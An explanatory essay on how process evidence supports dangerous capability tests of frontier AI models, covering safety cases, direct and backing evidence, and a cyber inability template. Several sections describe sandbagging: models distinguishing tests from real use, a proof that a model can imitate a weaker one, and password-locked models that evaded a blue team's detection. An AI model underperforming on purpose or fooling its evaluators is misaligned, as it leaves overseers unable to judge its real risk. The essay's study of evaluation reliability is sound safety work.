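# Process evidence and trust in dangerous capability tests of frontier AI models

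## Dangerous capability tests and why their results need support

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers and government institutes run these tests mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable available. No specification lists in advance everything a general-purpose model will be able to do. The skills that help a biologist rescue a failed experiment may also help someone who intends harm, and developers test the model to find out how far those skills extend.

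Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts, that companies and governments rely partly on dangerous capability tests for highly consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Many developers have also written the tests into company policy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, counted twelve frontier developers with a published safety framework as of April 2026. These frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, under which the developer adds safeguards or withholds a model if its tested capability crosses a threshold.

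A score below the threshold can clear a model for release without the extra safeguards. How much confidence the score deserves depends partly on who did the testing, how independent they were, how hard they tried, which version of the model they had and who checked the work. These facts are process evidence, which is evidence about how people carried out the testing rather than what it showed about the model.

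### Three forms of test

Most tests for misuse risks take one of three forms. In automated assessments, the model answers multiple-choice questions, responds to open-ended prompts or works through multi-step tasks with software tools, and a program usually grades the results. Zhang gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences, and a virology test from the organisation SecureBio has 322 questions, which PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical laboratory know-how. Developers apply the same method to other risks. For *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon ran its model on open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks to see how close it came to the company's threshold for automating AI research. Automated tests are easy to repeat and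 cover many topics, but they poorly reproduce the back-and-forth between a determined person and a chatbot.

Expert red-teaming comes closer to that. Specialists act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model, adapting their approach to its responses, so their findings depend on who they are. Bengio and colleagues report that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all significantly change what a red team finds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what people could manage with ordinary web search, so a reader learns that the model produced something alarming but not how much difference the model made.

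Human uplift studies directly measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than similar people do without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, compares the model with other public tools, namely internet search, open literature and community forums. In a March 2026 study that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with internet search alone. Such studies are expensive, and their results apply to real attackers only to the extent that the participants have similar skill and determination.

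The automated test is still useful alongside an uplift study. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, note that a technically skilled attacker could build an automated agent on top of the model that might be more capable than the same attacker typing questions into a chat window. A study of people chatting with the model would miss that risk.

### From a score to a claim about safety

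A test produces a number or a set of observations. Concluding from these that a model is safe enough to release takes an argument, which is usually called a safety case when written out in full. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that compliance with design rules was enough to make a plant or an aircraft safe. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe. Critics say that safety cases can create false assurance because sound ones are hard to write and review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little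 empirical evidence on how well they work.

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a new model 20 cyber tasks. Each is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden string of characters. The developer has set a threshold of 5 solved tasks because it thinks a model that solves that many might turn a novice into a competent attacker. The model solves 1 task, and the developer concludes that it cannot help a novice attacker.

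The *claim* is that last statement, which concerns the world outside the test. The *evidence* is the score of 1 out of 20. The *argument* connects the two. The developer cannot safely let novices attack real infrastructure, so it replaces the claim about real attacks with a claim about 20 exercises, and assumes that failure at the exercises implies failure at real attacks. Exercises that stand in for an untestable real-world ability are called *proxy tasks*. A *defeater* is a stated reason why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Goemans and colleagues list one that applies directly to the example: a developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to choose tasks at which its model does badly.

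The developer in the example is making an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. The developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm, or that the model would behave well despite having the ability. The inability argument is the simplest of the three to state and the best understood. It was also the main support for safety claims about frontier models when Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues surveyed the options in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024).

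Inability arguments have become harder to sustain for the strongest models. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers in 2025 could not rule out that new models had crossed a capability threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Inability arguments are still useful for less capable models, for higher thresholds that a model has not reached, and above all for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are published by the developer. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, so inability is one of the few arguments available.

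### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose the model had solved 12 of the 20 tasks. That would show that it can do tasks of this kind, unless it exploited a loophole in the test or the solutions were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. It might, for instance, have found the flag in a file that the testers had left exposed. Testers can look for both problems by reading the record of what the model did and by writing fresh tasks. If neither applies, the model can do at least this much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls a lower bound.

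A score of 1 is less conclusive. The model may lack the ability, as the developer claims, but other causes can produce the same score.

A test can understate what a model can do because the testers made a weak attempt. Barnett and Thiergart give an old but still convincing example. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A different team then put the same model inside better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had taken the first result as a measure of what the model could do would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

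The test may also be broken. The results record a failure by the model when a tool fails to start, the time limit cuts the model off halfway, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its format.

Models may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which is a precondition for performing differently in the two. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, offers a proof that a model can in principle answer exactly as a weaker model would, without its answers revealing this, if it can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw and knows how the evaluator perceives its answers. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in this way, because it has to respond identically to inputs it cannot tell apart, and a thorough evaluator will catch it.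 Mahran concludes that a safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show inability must assume the model's cooperation. The proof is idealised, since it assumes that the model can compute whatever pattern of replies the disguise requires. It also concerns only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for completing a task. Whether any real model could sustain so exact an imitation is an empirical question.

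David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is hard to dispute for superintelligent systems, which he was discussing, but it goes too far for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart, who are skeptical of testing, allow that evaluators of misuse risk only have to find what human attackers could get out of the model. If the testers have better access than any attacker will have, such as a version without safety training and the means to train it further on the dangerous task, then their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations fell well short of this standard, but testing teams can differ in how close they come to it.

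Not every gap in testing is a sign of hidden danger. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), narrow tests and contaminated data create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability exists. A low score is evidence that a model lacks a capability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the testers got the score.

### What a sceptical reader would ask about 1 out of 20

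Bad luck is the least of the worries. Imagine a model that solves a quarter of such tasks on average, so that its expected score sits right at the threshold of 5. If its successes are independent of one another, it would score 1 or 0 on only about 2.4% of runs. The more serious doubts concern causes that would hold the score down on every run, and repeating the same test does nothing about those. A sceptic would want to know:

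- Do the 20 tasks resemble what a novice attacker would need help with, and who picked them?
- Why is the threshold 5? Did anyone measure how novices and more skilled people score on the same tasks with only internet search?
- How hard did the testers try? Which tools did the model have, how many attempts did it get at each task, and did anyone train it further to see whether the score would rise?
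- Did all 20 tasks work? A task that no human expert could solve in the same set-up reveals nothing about the model.
- Did the model fail at the other 19 tasks, or did it refuse some of them? A refusal shows a safeguard at work, and an inability argument is not entitled to count on safeguards.
- Is there any sign that the model held back?
- Is the model that the developer tested the same one that it is about to release?
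- Did the testers know enough about cyberattacks to recognise a near miss, and did they stand to lose anything from a high score?
- Has anyone outside the team read the records and checked the conclusion?

Another 20 tasks would settle few of these. The answers lie mostly in the testers' set-up, their records and their relationship to the developer.

### Certificates for organisations and arguments about models

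A developer might respond to such questions with a certificate. Management-system certification is an outside body's finding that an organisation's procedures meet a standard. The first such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) describes it as a set of requirements for the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage how it develops, provides or uses AI, with a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations and issue the certificates.

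According to ISO, the 42001 standard deals with AI-related risks across an organisation rather than with the details of specific AI applications. A safety case is about one system in one setting, and Buhl and colleagues insist that it must argue that the system is safe enough, not merely report that the developer followed a good process. In the example, the developer could hold the same certificate whether its model had solved 1 task or 12. Goemans and colleagues include ISO 42001 audits in their template for a cyber inability argument, but only as indirect evidence that the testers made an adequate effort to draw out what the model could do.

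## Direct evidence and backing evidence

Goemans and colleagues distinguish a test score from indirect evidence about effort. Software safety engineering made a similar but more exact distinction earlier. Around 2000, most standards for safety-critical software, such as aircraft programs, prescribed a set of development techniques for each level of danger. Assessors accepted software largely because its developers had applied the right set. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, summed up this attitude as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

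Three safety engineers at the University of York wanted to start from claims about the software itself. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments* (2002), sorted evidence by how it bears on such a claim:

- *Direct evidence* shows that the software meets a safety goal.
- *Backing evidence* shows that the direct evidence "is soundly based".
- *Reinforcement evidence* shows that one can extrapolate from the direct evidence to a stricter goal than it could support alone.

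One example is a program that must deliver its output on time. An analysis of the longest time the program could take to run is direct evidence. Backing evidence would show that the staff were competent and that the analysis applies to the system as delivered, which requires configuration control (keeping track of versions). The safety record of systems already in service might provide reinforcement.

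In the hypothetical cyber test, where a model solved 1 of 20 tasks, the score and the transcripts are direct evidence of what the model can do. The testers' qualifications are backing evidence, and so is a log showing that they ran the same model the developer is about to release. Backing evidence affects only how far a reader should believe the score.

Weaver and colleagues give direct evidence the most weight, but they hold that the lowest-level claims in a safety argument, which rest on evidence rather than further reasoning, normally need both direct and backing evidence. They call for reinforcement only when those two together are too weak. Their scheme is a way of organising an argument, and they did not present it as tested. They called it unconventional, invited criticism and left a comparison with existing standards to future work.

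### The same terms in air traffic control

An early version of these ideas underlies SW 01, the rules for software in air traffic equipment in the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *CAP 670* (2019). The binding part of SW 01 sets five objectives, including that the software satisfies its safety requirements and that all the evidence comes from a known version of the software. The terms "direct" and "backing" are used in the guidance that follows, and a service provider may use another method if the CAA agrees. Providers who follow the guidance combine the two kinds of evidence for every claim.

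The CAA defines direct evidence as evidence "produced by an activity taking place or software behaviour occurring" that relates directly to the claim. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is credible and soundly based. The CAA has no category for reinforcement. Under its definitions, a good service record can provide direct evidence, provided that the software, hardware and operating environment are identical or sufficiently similar and the fault records are complete. A year of public use of an earlier AI model with no known attack would hardly meet those conditions, because the new model is probably more capable and people who misuse a chatbot do not file fault reports.

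A note under the definitions limits what a provider must supply: "Backing is only required for direct evidence actually produced". By definition, backing shows that some other piece of evidence is sound, so it also has no use without that other piece. A developer that ran no cyber test cannot offer its cyber team's skill as backing for a claim that its model is harmless, because there is no result for that skill to support.

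For test results, the CAA lists fifteen things that backing should establish. Several are the sceptic's questions about 1 out of 20 in older words. The provider should show that:

- the tests are thorough and represent the demands that the software will meet in service;
- the pass criteria correctly interpret the safety requirements;
- the testing was independent of the design work;
- the testing tools did not corrupt the results;
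- the testers accurately recorded the test environment and procedures.

For the most critical software, the CAA expects tests on a configuration identical to the one in operation. For other software, the provider may test on a different configuration but must identify the differences and assess their effect on the results.

The first item on that list shows that backing evidence and process evidence are not the same. Finding out whether 20 exercises represent real attacks requires comparing them with real attacks, which has little to do with the testers' conduct. Evidence is called "backing" because of its role in an argument and "process" because of its subject matter. Much process evidence serves as backing, but some does not, such as a certificate for a whole organisation that nobody has connected to a particular result.

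The same item can also be direct evidence for one claim and backing for another. In an example from the CAA, a provider submits test scripts and results and must show that they belong to the software version under assessment. The direct evidence for this claim is that every file has a unique number, under a version-management system that reviewers have checked. The backing is an audit of those numbers and reviews. The version numbers are therefore direct evidence for the claim about versions, but backing for the test result. Calling something "backing" is incomplete without naming the claim. Here the claim is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, unless another is named.

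A chain like this could go on forever, since someone could ask for an audit of the auditors. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose stopping at the point where no reasonable observer would deny that the cited item is positive evidence for the claim.

### Toulmin's backing

The word "backing" already had a technical meaning in the study of argument, introduced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Safety engineers who draw on him sometimes use it in his sense. In his best-known example, someone argues that Harry is presumably a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. This step depends on a rule, which Toulmin called a warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The backing is whatever makes the rule trustworthy, in this case the nationality statutes.

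Toulmin's backing therefore supports a rule of inference, while backing in the York and CAA sense supports an item of evidence. In Harry's example, backing in the York sense would be proof that the registrar in Bermuda kept honest records.

In the cyber example, the rule is that a model which fails these exercises cannot help a novice attack real systems. Toulmin's backing for this rule might be a study of how well scores on such exercises predict success in realistic attacks. Backing for the score would show that the tools worked, the graders were accurate and the right version was tested. A developer could fully back the score, but its argument would still fail without backing for the rule. The CAA makes this distinction slightly less clear by listing the representativeness of the tests under backing, and readers told that a safety case has "strong backing" should check which kind it has.

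### The confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues cover both kinds of support with two linked arguments. Every claim in the *safety argument* is about the system and its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. According to the paper, when engineers mix the two, the combined argument tends to be long and rambling, authors add material "just in case", and reviewers have trouble seeing what is missing.

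The two arguments meet at marked places that the paper calls assurance claim points. Each marks something that the safety argument takes for granted, and there are three types. The cyber example has at least one of each:

- At the *evidence*, the developer assumes that the score is trustworthy and suits the claim.
- At the *inference*, it assumes that failure at the exercises implies failure at real attacks.
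- At the *context*, it assumes that its definition of a novice attacker is the right one.

Backing evidence belongs mainly at the first of these points, and Toulmin's backing belongs at the second. A confidence argument is therefore broader than backing evidence. It is also an argument, whereas backing is material that an argument can cite. Hawkins and colleagues also observe that it is generally easier to argue for the integrity of evidence than for its appropriateness. This is a warning for AI testing, because a developer can document its handling of model versions perfectly and still have chosen the wrong tasks.

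At each point, the confidence argument must include reasons for belief, the remaining gaps in knowledge, and grounds for tolerating those gaps. A gap is tolerable if filling it is unlikely to reveal a problem, or if the conclusion would hold despite the problem. The paper's example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document that the word processor might have corrupted. The engineers can answer that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump would expose errors in the document.

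The same reasoning applies to a test score. Suppose the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, may have dropped the model's commands on 2 of the 20 tasks. Even if the model would otherwise have solved both, its score would rise only from 1 to 3, still below the threshold of 5. If the fault may have affected 6 tasks, the score could have been as high as 7, so the developer has to repair the harness and rerun those tasks.

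Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that writing a confidence argument for every assumption may be impractical in a large safety case. In such cases, they would concentrate on the assumptions that matter most for reducing risk. They base their claim that the separation helps on their own preliminary experience.

### Finding the assumptions behind a result

In 2006, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly used arguments about process to expose assumptions hidden in the evidence that developers submit for certification. Anyone who relies on a test report, for instance, makes the unstated assumptions that the staff followed the procedure and that the tools recorded what happened. Once someone writes these assumptions down as claims, a reviewer can ask for evidence for each one. The process argument is this written reasoning, and the evidence it cites is called backing evidence.

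*A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, by Hawkins and Kelly, describes a systematic way to search for such assumptions. They list everything that goes into a test (people, tools, a written procedure, test cases) and apply a prompt word to each. "Less" applied to people suggests testers who are not competent enough. "As well as" suggests developers who also test their own work. "Other than" applied to test cases suggests that someone defined the expected output wrongly. They then ask how each deviation could weaken the result, and they call the evidence that answers these doubts "process evidence".

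Their method carries over to AI, except that the dangerous error is a false failure. In ordinary software testing, the worry is a false pass, where an unreliable tool reports success although the required function is missing. A false failure does less harm there, because someone has to explain it before the product can ship. In an inability argument, however, failure is the reassuring result. If the grading program has the wrong answer for a task and marks the model's correct solution as a failure, the developer's case looks stronger, and nobody has a pressing reason to investigate. Backing for a low score therefore has to include a search for false failures.

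Engineers disagree somewhat about how much process evidence belongs in a safety case. In *Safety Justification Frameworks* (2012), which concerns control systems in nuclear plants, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a case based purely on behaviour would need no claims about process. Process evidence would matter only insofar as it affects claims about what the product does. But they also value it because it gives confidence that testers performed and recorded the tests properly and applied them to the correct subsystem. The two positions are consistent if the main claims leave out process, and process evidence instead helps a reader decide whether to believe a measurement. The York engineers give it a similar role.

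### Four hard cases

A rough way to classify an item of evidence when its type is unclear is to suppose that the model does have the dangerous capability and ask whether the item would probably look different. If it would, the item is direct evidence about the model. If it would look the same but affects how much the score can be trusted, it is backing evidence.

Before testing the new model, a laboratory can make a calibration record by running an older model of known ability on the same 20 tasks. Suppose it expects the older model to solve about 7, and it does. This record is backing evidence, even though it contains a test score, because the older model would have scored 7 whether or not the new one is dangerous. The result makes it unlikely that the tools were broken or that the grader rejected everything. If the older model had scored 0, the new model's score of 1 would be very weak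 evidence about its ability. The record cannot exclude a problem specific to the new model, such as sandbagging.

An expert's opinion that the model is safe is harder to classify, because it depends on what she based the opinion on. If she spent a week trying to get useful attack help from the model and failed, the record of that week is direct evidence and her experience is backing for it. If she only read the developer's transcripts, she has analysed direct evidence that already existed. She may notice a near miss that the score doesn't show, but a developer who cites the score and her opinion as separate findings is counting the same 20 attempts twice. If she relied on the developer's good reputation, her opinion summarises process evidence and adds no new information about the model.

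Even at its best, an expert's judgment that a model is safe is weak direct evidence. Hawkins and Kelly class manual assessments as reviews, which they describe as subjective and not repeatable. They add that a review cannot directly demonstrate that software meets a functional requirement. The word "safe" is also ambiguous, since the expert may be counting on the model's safeguards.

A clean audit of the test team is backing evidence if the auditors examined this test, for example by confirming that the team followed its protocol, kept every transcript and reported all the runs. The audit would have been just as clean if the model had solved 12 tasks, so it is not evidence of inability by itself. An audit from the year before that covered the team's general procedures is weaker backing, since someone still has to show that the team followed them in this test. A bad audit removes some or all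 of the reason to rely on the score, which leaves the reader closer to whatever they believed before the test, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

When a second laboratory reruns the test, the result is direct evidence, because the laboratory observes the model's behaviour afresh and a dangerous model might well score higher. This result needs backing of its own. It can also back the first result, because agreement between the two makes a mistake by the first laboratory less likely. In the CAA's terms, the rerun would belong to a secondary argument, which is an additional and independent argument for the same claim. Such an argument may use a similar justification from an independent team or an entirely different form of evidence. If the second laboratory only regrades the saved transcripts, its work is backing and not direct evidence, because the model does nothing new.

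When a second laboratory reruns a test and gets the same result, the amount of evidence this adds depends on what the two laboratories shared. If they used the same tasks and harness, both could get a score of 1 for the same bad reason. Weaver and colleagues therefore rank evidence from methods with different underlying theories above evidence from different applications of one theory.

The second laboratory might instead report that the model solved 9 tasks. Under the CAA's guidance, a provider must identify any evidence that contradicts its claim, and if it cannot resolve the contradiction, it should not treat the requirement as satisfied. The developer therefore cannot average the two scores and report 5. Unless a loophole or leaked solutions explain the score of 9, it is a lower bound on the model's capability, and the first laboratory has to find out why its own score was so much lower.

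## Where backing claims sit in an argument that a model lacks a capability

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), published their template in late 2024. Their aim was to spell out the argument developers make implicitly when they cite a low test score as a sign of safety. The template is a tree. Its top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and the test results are at the bottom. Most of the process evidence is in the lowest two levels.

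### From a cyber risk to a test score

Each label in the template starts with C for a claim, E for evidence or D for a defeater, followed by a number for the level. A label ending in "x" marks a claim that one step of the argument is adequate, such as a claim that a list of risks is complete.

The first step separates conventional cyberattacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. The developer tests only for conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet. For novel attacks, the developer relies on monitoring after release and on a plan for taking the model offline.

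In that branch, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through an example in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Their claim C3.1 is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to cover only the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones.

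The developer then replaces the risk model with proxy tasks in the form of two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding weaknesses and one on exploiting them. Each set has a threshold based on how well an apprentice would do. The developer claims separately that the exercises are good stand-ins (C5.1) and that the thresholds are in the right place (C5.2). Expert estimates and experiments with people of known skill can support both claims. Finally, the developer chooses a form of test, such as an automated one in which a human evaluator may give the model hints. This leads to claim C7.1, that the model did not score above the apprentice's level in this test.

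### The nodes that hold process evidence

The evidence for C7.1 (E7.1) is the test result and an independent review or second analysis of it, meant to rule out material errors in how the testers ran the test or read its results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied a safety-engineering method called Assurance 2.0 to the template. They treat C7.1 as following deductively from E7.1, so its probability given that evidence is 1. This is right if "score" means the number that the grading program recorded, but too high if it means the number of tasks the model solved, because a reviewer may overlook a faulty grader.

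Even an accurate score can understate what the model can do. The argument therefore includes claim C7.x, that there was no under-elicitation. This claim supports the inference from the score, which the review backs, to the model's ability.

To support C7.x, the developer has to rule out both "prosaic" under-elicitation (claim C8.1) and sandbagging (claim C8.2). In prosaic under-elicitation, the testers make less effort than the attacker foreseeably would, so how much effort is enough depends on the attacker. A modest attempt can be enough when the concern is novices, but the testers need the best methods known when the concern is a state's hackers.

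The template offers three items of evidence for these claims:

- E8.1 is evidence about the elicitation process. At its strongest, it is a report with transcripts of individual runs, which an independent reviewer has checked. Goemans and colleagues also include adherence to outside guidelines, such as those of the testing organisation METR, and the results of governance audits, including ISO 42001 audits. They call these "more indirect evidence".
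- E8.2 is a record that the evaluators monitored leaderboards and developer forums to learn how other people were getting more out of similar models.
- E8.3 is evidence from supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of successfully completed tasks.

Some of these items bear more directly on the result than others. Watching a leaderboard supports the score only if the testers then used what they found. The fine-tuning evidence is partly direct, because a model with a hidden ability might well score higher after the training, but the record of how the testers carried out that training is backing.

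Two defeaters apply to the claim of adequate effort. The first, D8.1, is that evaluators cannot see every improvement other people make to similar models, since some have reasons to keep quiet. The second, D8.2, is that sophisticated attackers may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a state's private database of software vulnerabilities. Better records of the test would not remove either doubt, because both concern methods or data that people outside the laboratory have. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more conservative threshold instead. In the 1-of-20 example, if the developer thinks undisclosed methods could let the model solve three more tasks, it could lower the threshold from 5 to 2. The score of 1 would still pass, but a score of 3 would not. D8.2 matters little in that example, because a novice is unlikely to have a private database of vulnerabilities.

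Barrett and colleagues estimated a 62% probability that defeater D8.1 would hold and a 73% probability that D8.2 would. Their panel of experts was 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as macroeconomist and futurist. The estimates changed little when they repeated the exercise ten times, but this shows only that the method is repeatable. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on a real safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

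The last node, C8.x, holds that ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways for a test to under-elicit. Goemans and colleagues assume this without evidence. They also assume that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, but that claim, unlike C8.x, is true by definition. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that careless training can accidentally teach a model to hide an ability, for instance when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. Such a model is not hiding the ability strategically, and its testers may have worked hard to elicit it, so the case is not clearly sandbagging or ordinary under-elicitation. A developer who uses the template should either argue for C8.x or record it as a gap and explain why the gap is tolerable.

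### Sandbagging since 2024

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described sandbagging as hypothetical and thought that frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They also considered it less relevant to a case that deals only with misuse. By December 2025, Taylor and colleagues could cite studies in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems.

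In their own experiment, a red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find out which models were sandbagging in this way. Using transcripts, prompting and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. When the rules also allowed it to train the models, it classified two correctly.

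This weakens the support that E8.1 can give to C8.2, since an independent reviewer who reads every transcript may still miss a model that imitates a weaker one well. Fine-tuning worked better. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but training on other kinds of task did not. Some honest models also improved, so the blue team could not treat a higher score as proof of sandbagging.

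An inability argument does not need that proof. If the score stays at 1 after suitable training, the developer has some reason to believe the score, whether or not the model was holding back before. If it rises to 9, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability, whatever the reason for the earlier score. E8.3 therefore supports the general claim of no under-elicitation (C7.x) better than the specific claim of no sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same base model.

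### A backing argument for 1 out of 20

Suppose the model in the running example is called Larch, the checkpoint is 0412, the 20 exercises are called Cyber-20, and the testers ran them from 4 to 8 May 2026. The developer could make five claims to support the conclusion that the score of 1 is a sound measure of what this checkpoint can do on these exercises.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
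|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The people who ran Cyber-20 on Larch checkpoint 0412 on 4–8 May 2026 could recognise a near miss on each kind of task in it. | The duty log for that week, and the same people's marks on older transcripts with known outcomes | The older transcripts came from a weaker model, whose near misses were easier to spot. |
| Independence | Nobody who ran or graded Cyber-20 on Larch checkpoint 0412 on 4–8 May 2026 stood to gain from a low score. | Contracts, bonus terms and reporting lines for each person in the duty log | The outside firm that did the grading is bidding for the developer's next contract. |
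| Elicitation | On Cyber-20, on 4–8 May 2026, the testers gave Larch checkpoint 0412 at least the tools, attempts and further training that a novice attacker could foreseeably arrange. | A log of every set-up they tried, with its score, including the score after fine-tuning on similar tasks | A free hacking tool that novices already use was missing from the set-ups. |
| Version control | Every Cyber-20 run on 4–8 May 2026 used Larch checkpoint 0412, which is the checkpoint the developer will release. | A digital fingerprint of the model file in each run log, which matches the fingerprint of the release file | The released product will include a web search tool that the tested version lacked. |
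| Review | A person outside the test team read every transcript from Cyber-20 on Larch checkpoint 0412 on 4–8 May 2026 and found no solved task marked as a failure. | The reviewer's notes and a separate mark for each transcript | The test team selected the transcripts and may have left some out. |

The repetition is tedious, but it lets a reader check immediately that all five claims concern the same event. The defeaters are open questions, and the developer has to answer each one or accept the doubt it leaves. The developer could answer the last one by comparing the number of transcripts with the number of runs the computer system recorded.

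Barrett and colleagues distinguish defeaters by their target, which affects how a developer can answer them. The missing transcripts *undermine* the evidence for the review, and the developer can fix this by handing them over. The weaker model's transcripts *undercut* the inference from good marks to competence on this test, so the developer needs marks on harder transcripts. A fingerprint that did not match would *rebut* the version claim outright, and the developer could not answer it with more paperwork.

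The effect of a false claim also depends on which of the five it is. If the graders had a financial interest, a reader will trust the score less but can still use the transcripts. If the wrong checkpoint was tested, the other four claims may still be true, but they describe a model that isn't being released.

Only two of the five backing claims have an obvious place in the template. Review belongs at E7.1 and elicitation at C8.1. No numbered claim states that the testers were competent or that they tested the version due for release. The template covers independence mainly through outside review and validation. Some of these gaps were deliberate. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary written to accompany the paper, notes that a full safety case would also argue that the relevant staff have appropriate knowledge and training.

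The institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. One misgraded task matters little at Larch's score of 1 but could change the decision at a score of 4.

Nothing in the table establishes that these five claims are enough. Even if an independent, competent team tested the right checkpoint, worked hard and had a reviewer read every transcript, a model that sandbagged in a way that survived fine-tuning would still score 1.

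### Claims about an organisation and claims about a result

A developer might prefer to write "our evaluators are qualified" in the first row. That could be true even if a contractor ran Cyber-20, or if the qualified staff specialized in website security and half the exercises involved taking apart compiled programs. To count this claim as support for the score, a reader has to assume that the qualified people ran this test and that their qualifications cover its tasks.

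The reworded claim includes both assumptions, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of each. CVs and training certificates support the original claim, but the new one needs the duty log and marks on transcripts of the same kind. The new claim is also easier to refute, because an unfamiliar name in the log would cast doubt on it, whereas almost nothing in the records of 4–8 May could show that the organisation's evaluators are unqualified in general.

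Developers may be tempted to make general claims in the other rows too, such as "we use independent testers" or "we follow METR's guidelines". The governance audits in E8.1 raise the same problem. Goemans and colleagues define these as audits of the organisation, including its quality management, incentive structures and division of responsibilities. The developer has to show that the team followed the audited procedure on 4–8 May, that the procedure covers elicitation, and that it requires enough effort to match a novice attacker. The audit report may show that the procedure covers elicitation, but showing that the effort is enough requires an argument about attackers.

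General claims can still save work. If an audit shows that nobody can alter the run logs in a system after the fact, this supports every test logged there, and the developer need only show that the Cyber-20 logs were in that system. Similarly, according to Buhl and colleagues, a developer that cites compliance with its own safety framework must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

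### How later safety cases handle backing

Later work has mostly stated the assumptions behind each step more explicitly, without adding a standard set of claims about the testers. Barrett and colleagues expand parts of the cyber template by writing out the warrants behind its steps. One warrant is that a rehearsal for taking a model offline is representative of real conditions, and they raise the possible objection that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Each warrant in that case has the same identifier as the claim it supports, which makes it harder to include a general assurance that isn't tied to a particular claim.

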